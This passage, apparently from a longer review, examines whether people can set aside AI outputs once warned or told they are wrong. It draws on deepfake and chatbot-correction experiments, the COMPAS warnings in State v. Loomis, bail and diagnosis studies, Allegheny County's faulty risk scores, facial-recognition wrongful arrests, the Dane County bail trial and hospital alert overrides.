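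Unusually, many viewers already suspected that the videos were fake, so the fact-checks gave them little new reason to change their minds. But the videos did damage even among suspicious viewers, which suggests that a fake can change how people feel about someone without convincing them of anything. For the reviewer, this would mean entering 40 and still feeling uneasy about the mother.

The fading is encouraging for voters, who may have weeks before an election, but it would not help the reviewer, who has to enter her rating the same afternoon.

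### Chatbots whose claims are rebutted

In some experiments, corrections have removed all of the measured influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In one condition, the chatbot argued that the theory was true. In the first study (1,092 participants across all conditions), this raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief also ended below its starting point in a second study, which used a standard version of the model.

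If each person's starting belief is used as D0, the correction in the first study removed about 140% of the influence. The excess over 100% may reflect ordinary learning rather than overcorrection. The second conversation argued against the theory, and most of the theories were false, so people who had never talked to the first chatbot might also have ended up below their starting belief. Costello and colleagues did not include such a group. Their result shows that beliefs created by an AI system can be reversed when people receive a detailed rebuttal, which a one-line flag does not provide.

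In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a friendly chatbot gave 120 people false health information, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Each person later received a correction from a web page, an "expert" chatbot or the original chatbot. Belief in the false information fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but people trusted the original chatbot more when it had corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when another source had corrected it (about 4.8). The experiment had no group that never heard the false information, so it cannot show how much of that information's influence remained.

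### Labels that give only the origin

PsyPost reports an experiment in which labelling political messages as AI-written did not make them any more or less persuasive, even though 92% of participants believed the authorship label. This may look like a more complete failure to disregard AI output.

These participants had no reason to disregard the messages, because labeling a message's source does not declare the message false. The strength of an argument that a policy would reduce traffic depends on its reasons, and a machine can give good reasons. A reader who believes the label and is still persuaded may have judged the argument on its merits.

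Origin matters more for pictures, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. In the first, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not significant. Everyone saw an image, so these figures don't show how close the labels brought belief to what it would have been without any image.

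The EU's AI Act requires anyone who deploys an AI system to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky gave people a stronger notice by telling them that a particular video was fake and explaining that such videos show things that never happened. The video still influenced people, so a label that only discloses artificial origin is unlikely to remove a deepfake's influence. Such a label would do even less for the reviewer, who knew from the beginning that software had produced the 85.

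### From a fake video to a risk score

Unlike a risk score, a fake confession gives people a story about what happened. In the transcript from Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, Carter falls silent while someone walks past his table, then reveals that the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. These details explain how the crime happened and why the police have not solved it. A risk score of 85 doesn't explain anything about the family. If stories are harder to disregard than bare numbers, the video experiments overstate how much influence a flagged score would keep.

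Vividness may matter less than it seems. A separate PsyPost article describes an Irish experiment that presented fabricated stories about politicians as video, audio or plain text. According to its headline, the deepfakes "may not beat plain text misinformation". A written list of reasons beside a score could therefore be about as hard to disregard as a video. The reviewer also has a file to draw on, whereas participants in the confession experiments had almost no other evidence.

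Other differences suggest that a flagged score could keep more influence than a flagged video. The reviewer's software belongs to her office, and she has probably seen it give sensible scores before, whereas the videos came from no familiar source. The score is also on the scale she must use, which encourages anchoring, while a confession does not suggest a number. Finally, the participants who saw deepfakes were usually warned first, so they could watch sceptically, but the reviewer had ten minutes to read the file with the 85 in mind before anyone told her it was wrong.

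These differences have opposite effects, and no experiment measures how large those effects are. The video experiments are therefore good evidence that an AI output can still have some influence on people despite a clear flag, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage for risk scores. The ChatGPT article is a better match for a machine-written case summary, since people read it before learning that it was misleading.

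A diagnosis is partly like a score and partly like a story. Suppose an AI system suggests pneumonia, and the doctor then learns that the system analysed another patient's X-ray. Pneumonia would still explain her patient's fever and cough, so the suggestion may keep influencing her after the correction, as the fake witness's accusation did with participants in the video experiments. But she can order a new X-ray, whereas those participants could not check whether Carter had taken the money.

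Advice against a treatment could leave an influence that is harder to notice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI system sometimes recommended avoiding a good treatment plan for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants' choice of the plans it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Nobody withdrew the advice in this study, but suppose participants had then learned that it concerned another patient, and their choice of those plans had risen only to 10%. About half of the influence would have remained, although no participant would have appeared to follow the AI.

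## Experiments with general warnings about an AI system

The reviewer's colleague knew which score was wrong. Often people know only that a system makes mistakes, so they can only give its users a general warning. Researchers have tested such warnings on bail decisions and simulated diagnoses, which resemble the reviewer's work more than fake videos do. But unlike the reviewer, the participants weren't told which outputs were wrong or asked to disregard any.

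### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that compares a defendant with data on other offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales.

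The presentence report already contained a warning that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless gave the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

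Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, partly because the company keeps its formula secret. The judge answered that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that explanation when it upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judge may have been right, but nobody observed what sentence the judge would have given after reading a report without scores. The students tested by Wilson and colleagues were often wrong when they denied that a number had influenced them.

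The justices had conflicting research to consider. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, while a 2007 report for California's prison department could not recommend it for use on individuals. An analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, had found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a wrongly high rating, which the company disputed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to use COMPAS, but required any presentence report with its scores to carry five cautions:

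- The company treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
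- The developers intended the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The stated purpose was to help judges "better assess the weight to be given" to the scores. The warning is general in the strict sense, since it applies equally to every score the tool produces. It gives a judge little help with the hardest of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, knowing the direction and size of a bias. A judge who reads that the formula is secret has a reason to doubt the scores, but cannot tell from this whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. Only the caution about minority offenders suggests a direction, and it does not indicate how large the bias might be.

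The Wisconsin Supreme Court also limited what judges may use the scores for, which is closer to an instruction to disregard. A judge may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may be one factor, but not the deciding one, in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

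In practice these questions are hard to separate. A judge who concludes that an offender cannot safely stay in the community has nearly decided on prison. To follow the rule, the judge would have to give the score some weight on the first question and then, minutes later, none on the second. The experiments that followed tested the cautions but did not test this harder task.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court was right to worry about COMPAS but wrong to rely on human oversight as the remedy. On this view, leaving the decision to judges' discretion eased the court's concerns without reducing the harm the tool could do. That criticism is partly an empirical claim about what people do after reading the cautions, and the court gave no sign that anyone had tested their effect.

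### The court's warnings and bail decisions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, ran that test with 878 Americans who had jury experience. The participants judged fifty past cases, estimating how likely the defendant was to reoffend and deciding whether to grant bail (release before trial). The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

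According to the abstract on Max Planck Law's page for *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the court's warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. Participants also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the machine's predictions had low accuracy, and when they included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

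The estimates could change without the decisions changing, because a bail decision, like a guilty verdict, can stay the same when the judgment behind it shifts. An official who must enter a number, however, would pass the whole shift on to whoever reads that number.

The warnings may also have had no effect because the predictions changed few bail decisions to begin with. Participants normally made an initial decision before they saw the prediction, and they may have been reluctant to change it. Engel and Grgić-Hlača therefore also ran a version without the initial decision, and the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions. Prior commitment is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the predictions could have had little influence for other reasons.

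The researchers then tried to make participants more careful by telling them how cases had turned out and paying them for matching the true outcomes, which had a small and only weakly significant effect. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the machine's advice significantly less often. But the extra caution was misdirected, because participants followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth.

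Participants did not know whether the defendant had reoffended, so they could not tell which predictions were accurate. They must have reacted to something that tends to accompany accuracy, possibly how extreme the prediction was. A defendant either reoffends or does not, so the most accurate predictions are very high ones for people who reoffend and very low ones for people who don't. If strong warnings make people especially suspicious of extreme predictions, they will reject some of the tool's best advice along with its worst mistakes. If the tool works reasonably well, they will reject more good advice than bad.

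That explanation is speculative, and the graphical warnings were added to feedback and payment, so a warning alone might not produce the same pattern. The result does show that less reliance on an AI system is a poor measure of success by itself, because counting only how often people followed the advice would have made the strongest package look best.

### A disclaimer and altered scores

A smaller experiment tested one sentence of the Wisconsin warning on 225 online workers in the United States. They read profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The researchers assigned 75 people to each of three groups and paid a bonus to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time.

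| What the workers saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Defendant's profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and a caution about possible bias against minorities | 53.5% |
| (COMPAS alone) | 65.0% |

The formula for the share of influence removed gives 78%, but that figure is meaningless here because neither the score nor the caution significantly changed accuracy. Accuracy is also a poor measure of influence, because a score can change many answers from wrong to right and just as many from right to wrong, leaving the total number correct unchanged.

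When the researchers asked workers how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution. Some workers had ignored the scores, some had relied on them heavily, and others had used them as a starting point or to check their own judgment.

A follow-up experiment measured influence more directly. The researchers showed the same 40 profiles to two new groups of workers, but lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Workers gave defendants an average risk rating of 3.88 when they saw the lowered scores and 5.96 when they saw the raised ones. The two versions of a score differed by at most six points, so the 2.08-point gap in ratings is at least 35% of the difference in scores. The researchers' own index of influence, averaged over the 40 defendants, was 57%.

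COMPAS scores therefore strongly influenced the ratings, even though the earlier experiment had found no significant change in accuracy. The researchers called this anchoring and described it as a cognitive bias. Collins's objection to the student-grade experiments applies here too. The workers had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the scores, and the real tool was considerably more accurate than they were, so it was reasonable for them to give its scores substantial weight.

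Nobody in the follow-up experiment received a caution. A much better test of the Wisconsin warning would combine the two designs, giving everyone altered scores and half of each group the five cautions. If the cautions worked, the gap of 2.08 points would shrink. Flagging the altered scores would then show how much more people can discount false outputs when they know which ones are false.

### Calibration and its cost

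A general warning gives people a reason to calibrate, or match their reliance on a system to its reliability. Suppose the reviewer's own estimate for a family is 40, the score is 85, and she thinks the software is about as accurate as she is. The best weight for the score is then 0.5, and she should enter 62.5. If a warning convinces her that the software's typical error is twice her own, the best weight falls to 0.2 and she should enter 49. The score still raises her rating by nine points, but that would be a failure only if someone had told her that this score was worthless.

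Sometimes a warning should not change how much a reviewer relies on the software. If she already believes that a fifth of its scores are badly wrong, she learns nothing from a notice that states that figure. The notice might still help by prompting her to check each score against the file. But if she can't tell the good scores from the bad, she can only trust every score a little less, which makes her less accurate when the software is better than she is.

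The cost is easy to calculate for yes-or-no predictions. When a person and an AI system disagree, one of them must be right. Across all cases, the number in which only the AI is right exceeds the number in which only the person is right by exactly the difference between their accuracies. If a warning makes someone who used to follow the AI go her own way in a random share of the disagreements, then

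Loss of accuracy = share of disagreements × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time, and unaided workers were right 54.2% of the time. A worker who sided with COMPAS in every disagreement would therefore be right 65.0% of the time. If a warning led her to trust her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy would drop by 5.4 points, to 59.6%. For a person with an unaided accuracy of 75%, the same warning would raise accuracy by five points, from 65% to 70%.

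A general warning can therefore improve decisions if people are more accurate than the system or if they can work out which of its outputs are wrong. Neither was true in the bail experiments, since participants were probably less accurate than the system and had no way to check a prediction about the next two years.

### When people can see the mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, gave warnings a much better chance of working. Participants played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease in tissue images. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. People could do this almost perfectly without help.

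In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples while a simulated AI system labelled each one positive or negative. The AI labelled 50 correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which were all the samples with 40% dark cells in the first experiment and all those with 60% dark cells in the other two. Participants then classified 25 more samples with the AI switched off, including five of the kind it had mislabelled. Errors on those five measured how far participants had picked up the AI's bias, which can persist after the AI is switched off.

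The figures below are the shares of misleading samples that participants got wrong. Those for the second experiment are averages of two published subgroups.

| Group | People | Errors in the first phase | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told that 80% are correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
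| Experiment 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, but no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

#### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

The first experiment, with 175 university students, compared two ways of stating how often the AI was right or wrong, one emphasising its accuracy and the other its risk of error. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error protected people better. Students given that version did make fewer errors than those given the other, but the difference was not significant. The clearest result was that students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than uninformed students in the second half of the AI phase. Over the whole phase, the difference among the three groups fell just short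 of significance (p = 0.068) in an analysis that allowed for which version of the instructions students had received.

Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also compared describing an AI as having a 20% error rate with describing it as 80% accurate. People given either description were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than people given no information, and the wording made no difference. Stating a system's error rate may well be useful, but the evidence for choosing one wording over the other is weak.

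The AI's true error rate was 16.7%. The uninformed students estimated it at 22% on average, closer than those told "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%), yet they copied the AI's mistakes most often. Knowing how often a system is wrong does not help a person much with a particular sample unless it makes them look at that sample more carefully.

#### A general warning, tested twice

The second experiment used a vaguer message, with no error rate or description of the kind of sample on which the AI failed. All participants read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased and make erroneous recommendations. The warned group made significantly fewer errors on the misleading samples (p = 0.005), though participants could find the AI's mistakes by looking at the samples.

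The third experiment repeated the second and added a D0 group, who worked without the AI throughout, so both measures from the three-group test can be calculated. With the AI on, the warning removed only about 10% of the AI's influence on decisions about the misleading samples, leaving a residual of 28 percentage points. With the AI off, the warning removed half of the influence that remained, leaving 9 points.

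The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute nevertheless infer that the warning reduced the bias people later showed on their own, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never seen the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned group's error rate of 15% is exactly halfway between the unwarned group's 24% and the 6% of the group without AI. The difference between the warned group and the group without AI would have been significant if tested alone (p ≈ 0.04), and lost significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons. The data are better described as showing that the warning removed half of the bias than that it protected people from it, and even the estimate of half has a wide margin of error.

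With the AI on, the general warning reduced errors by 12.5 percentage points in the second experiment and 3 in the third. Each estimate has a margin of roughly 10 to 12 points, so chance could explain why the warning seemed to work in one experiment and not the other. The average reduction, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about 9 points, plus or minus 7. With the AI off, the average reduction is about 12 points, plus or minus 6.

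By these calculations, the warning probably reduces the AI's influence. If the third experiment's 4% is the baseline for both, the warning removed a little under a third of that influence while the AI was on, though the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 60%. Spearing and colleagues' general warning before a misleading ChatGPT article removed a similar share, 30%, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

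#### Why the effect was small

Even a third is disappointing for this task, because participants working alone got about 97% of the 60 samples right, against 83% for the AI. By the formula above, almost any reduction in reliance should have helped them. They could also see every mistake the AI made. Most of those who received AI help said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its recommendations, including 85% of the warned group in the third experiment.

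The timing of the warning may be part of the explanation. Participants read it once, before they started, and then saw at least ten correct recommendations before the AI made its first mistake. In the third experiment, both groups with AI help followed the AI's mistakes more often in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. Repeating the warning halfway through would test whether its effect had worn off.

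People had some insight into their own reliance on the AI. In all three experiments, those who reported following it more also made more errors on the misleading samples, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. Wilson's students had less insight into how irrelevant numbers influenced them, perhaps because agreeing with a visible label is easier to notice than shifting an estimate towards a number. Correlations of this size still leave about two-thirds or more of the variation between people unexplained.

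#### When the AI is right

The third experiment also shows how the warning affected people when the AI was right. People working alone misclassified 13% of the samples with 40% dark cells, which the AI labelled correctly. With its help, the error rate fell to 3% without the warning and 5% with it, so the warned group kept most of the benefit. Over all 60 samples, the warning made little difference. People made an average of 1.9 errors alone, 3.9 with the AI, and 3.8 with the AI and the warning.

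General warnings could do more harm where people cannot check the AI for themselves. Vicente and Matute describe a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. The warning affected their trust more than what they could see of the model's performance. If a child welfare office put a permanent notice about bias above every risk score, reviewers could likewise discount accurate scores for families who needed a visit.

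Warnings also do not reliably reduce reliance. In an experiment by Vered and colleagues, also cited by Vicente and Matute, people who knew that the AI's advice was not always correct and that they could change it still followed its incorrect recommendations. People who had formed a bad impression of the AI at the start were more reluctant to accept its advice. Seeing a system fail may persuade people more than reading that it can, but it may also make them less willing to accept good advice.

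### Warnings about a writing assistant

People build a writing assistant's suggestions into their own sentences, whereas in a classification task the AI's label stays separate from the person's answer. Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied assistants whose suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. People's attitudes moved towards that side, and reportedly neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented the change.

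Source confusion would explain this result. After the debriefing, a writer knows that the assistant was biased, but she still has to work out which opinions in her text she would have held anyway. She may also have been persuaded by a sound argument.

The debriefing is more like a flag than the warnings about COMPAS or tissue samples are, because it concerns an assistant that is known to be biased and that the person has already used. If the reviewer's software had drafted the opening paragraph of her case note instead of producing an 85, she might have rewritten half of it before the phone rang. Her colleague could tell her to ignore the draft, but by then she would think of much of it as her own.

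## Records from courts, child welfare, policing and hospitals

In the experiments, people judged fictional officials, past defendants and coloured cells, so their mistakes harmed nobody. Records from real work show how people use an output when the decision affects a family, suspect or patient. But these records rarely include comparable decisions by people who never saw the output, and nobody in the cases below told staff to disregard a particular output.

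### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline a predictive tool. Call workers hear an allegation of abuse or neglect and decide whether to screen the call in, which sends a social worker to the family. The tool uses county records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the call gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

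The tool displayed some wrong scores because faulty database queries returned zeros for facts about a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls, from January 2015 to December 2017, in which workers had a choice. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

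Workers screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls is somewhat larger than nine points. Workers did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest.

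The county discovered the fault only later, so the workers had no warning. However, they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the tool was reading as zero. They had also learned the job without a score, so they knew how to interpret those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the tool's lack of displayed reasons may also have mattered. A list of factors could have exposed the false zeros, but workers might instead have trusted the list and not opened the records.

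The workers did less well when scores were too high, which is the reviewer's situation. Except in the highest band, they screened in calls with inflated scores about as often as calls for which the same score was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found a different pattern among Maryland judges, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Perhaps people are quickest to correct the error they most want to avoid, which for a call worker is missing a child in danger. Many of the inflated scores may also have been too close to the correct ones for anyone to notice the error.

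Workers can follow wrong scores less often than correct ones and still be influenced by them. Suppose a worker always averages the displayed score with her own reading of the records. Two families both have a displayed score of 13, but the records suggest 13 for the first and 19 for the second. She judges them to be 13 and 16, so she is more likely to screen in the second family. The wrong score has still lowered her judgment of that family by three points, and she may not have suspected that it was wrong.

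One result is harder to explain this way. Among calls that qualified as mandatory under their correct score, workers screened in about the same share at every displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. A worker who gave every score half the weight would have screened in fewer of the calls with low displayed scores. But workers had screened in only 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory before the tool arrived, compared with 71% afterwards. If the rate was the same at every displayed score, it must have risen even for families shown with low scores, and those scores are unlikely to have caused the rise. Workers may have started reading the records more closely, or the mix of calls may have changed.

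De-Arteaga and colleagues cannot reproduce the fault, so they cannot identify the earlier calls it would have affected. The 57% therefore has no D0, the unexposed group in the three-group test, to be compared with. Without any score, workers might still have screened in 57% of those families, or closer to 45%, their overall rate in both periods.

### Facial recognition matches as leads

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the people who look most similar. Many police departments allow officers to use a match as a lead but not as grounds for arrest. This is a partial instruction to disregard, because officers may use the match to decide whom to investigate but must ignore it when deciding whether the evidence justifies an arrest. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's limits on risk scores in sentencing similarly allow judges to use the scores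 for some purposes but not others.

Officers often treat a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 departments with detailed enough records and found that 15 had arrested people identified by a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

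The Post also identified eight wrongful arrests, including that of Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis. A detective investigating an assault on a security guard submitted a blurry image of a man wearing a hood and a surgical mask, and Gatlin was among the people the software returned. The city's policy called such results "nonscientific" and did not allow them as the sole basis for a decision. Officers showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered little of the attack. He first leaned towards another man, but an officer steered him to Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail. A judge later ruled that the identification could not be used.

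The officers obtained a second piece of evidence, but it was not independent of the match. The software selects people because they resemble the perpetrator, so a witness may pick an innocent lookalike from a line-up for the same reason. If a witness would pick the real perpetrator 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike selected by the software 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures after learning of the match.

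Better software would not prevent every such arrest. In one of the Post's eight cases, the software correctly identified a man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. According to his lawyer, the police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

#### Cases since the investigation

US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent nearly six months in custody, part of it also for unrelated probation violations. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run a photograph from a fake identity card through facial-recognition software. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, Fargo's then police chief acknowledged that his detectives had wrongly assumed that the bank's surveillance pictures had been checked too. They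 therefore believed the match to Lipps was better supported than it was.

Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Lipps has sued the city and a detective. She notes in her complaint that West Fargo and state policies forbid exclusive reliance on a match. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays Fox News, adds that West Fargo police reportedly reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If so, only one of the two neighbouring departments followed the rule. The courts have yet to rule on the allegations.

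After the Lipps case, Fargo stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of facial recognition leads. Detroit had already tightened its rules in a 2024 settlement with a man its police had wrongly arrested. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to require officers to collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the ruling allows a man to continue his suit against a detective in Florence. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

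None of these records measures how much the lead-only rules change officers' behaviour. That would require comparing officers who work under a rule with similar officers who do not. The Post counted departments rather than matches, so its figures do not show how many matches officers correctly set aside, and it could judge only departments that kept detailed records. The records also don't include officers who compared the same photographs without knowing that software had selected one. Police would probably never have looked at Gatlin without the match, but that does not show how much the match influenced them once they had his photograph and the witness's doubtful answer.

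### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, provides a comparison that these records lack, with decisions made without algorithmic advice. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners there decided whether to release arrested people on a signed promise to return, known as a signature bond, or require cash bail. A clerk calculated risk scores for every case from the person's age and criminal history. The commissioner received the scores and a recommendation, and was free to ignore them, only if the case number ended in an even digit.

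*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that the assessment seemed to have little overall effect. Across 1,891 cases, commissioners set cash bail in 25.2% of hearings without the assessment and 25.6% with it. These averages combine changes in opposite directions. The percentages below are calculated from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which used a slightly updated version of the same data.

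| What the tool recommended | Cash bail when the recommendation was hidden | Cash bail when the commissioner saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 points |

Seeing the recommendation made commissioners more likely to follow it in both rows. Overall, their decisions agreed with it in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when it was hidden. The difference of 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about four, measures the recommendation's influence. Without the hidden cases, the 75.5% could be mistaken for heavy reliance, because nobody could tell how often the commissioners would have made the same decisions anyway.

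The effect was larger for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 58% when the assessment was hidden and 45% when it was available, according to the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less.

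A score probably matters most when the other evidence is balanced. PBS Wisconsin describes the case of Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had once missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called the decision on cash bail a "close call" and followed the recommendation to release him on a signature bond. Asmus might have done the same without it, so only the comparison across many cases can show whether such recommendations influence decisions.

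Decisions changed with the assessment, but new criminal activity was about as common, occurring in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the tool may have classified risk poorly and that bail deterred few people. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no improvement in the accuracy of the decisions, so a commissioner would have lost little by ignoring the tool.

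The trial has groups D0 and D1 of the three-group test but not D2, because no commissioner saw an assessment and was then told that it was wrong. If D2 were added and the instruction removed half of the 5.6 points, researchers would need roughly 3,800 hearings per group, about four times as many as in the interim data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

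Doctors reject software's advice far more often than Dane County's commissioners did. Hospital systems display an alert when, for example, a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact. Many of these alerts apply fixed rules rather than AI predictions. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

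These figures do not necessarily show that professionals find it easy to set a computer's output aside, because many of the alerts deserved to be overridden. At one medical centre in the review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alerts that appear by mistake, including a prompt meant for hospital admissions that appeared when outpatient staff opened a record. Doctors can also get into the habit of dismissing every alert without reading it, including the important ones.

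Doctors sometimes have a good reason to override an alert because they know something its rule leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes may slow their breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of them. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had previously used such a painkiller and 4% of the others. Like the Allegheny call workers, they probably relied on information beyond what the system gave them, in this case how the patient had fared before.

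The override rate also depends on how the hospital designs its alerts. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the design does not explain the whole difference, but ignoring a reminder takes far less effort than ignoring a mandatory alert. Doctors also usually see drug alerts after choosing a drug, so unlike the reviewer, they already have a decision to defend.

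An override shows only that the doctor did not take the recommended action. She may still have lowered the dose, ordered a test or watched the patient more closely because of the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports what happened with 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them and chose a reason from a list:

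- 283 times, they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement.
- 188 times, they planned to review the patient's chart.
- 179 times, they planned to discuss the matter with the patient.
- 11 times, they planned to order a different dose.
- 81 times, they had some other reason.

In 89% of the overrides, the doctor named a further step in the patient's care. Some would have taken that step anyway, and others may have clicked the nearest reason just to close the alert. Without similar patients whose doctors received no alert, the log cannot show how many doctors took the step because of the alert.

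### A clinician who learned to predict the model

An AI model can also influence decisions about patients when nobody has consulted it about them. Kwong and colleagues described such a case at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where researchers were testing a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine. They ran a silent trial, in which a model processes data from new patients without informing their care.

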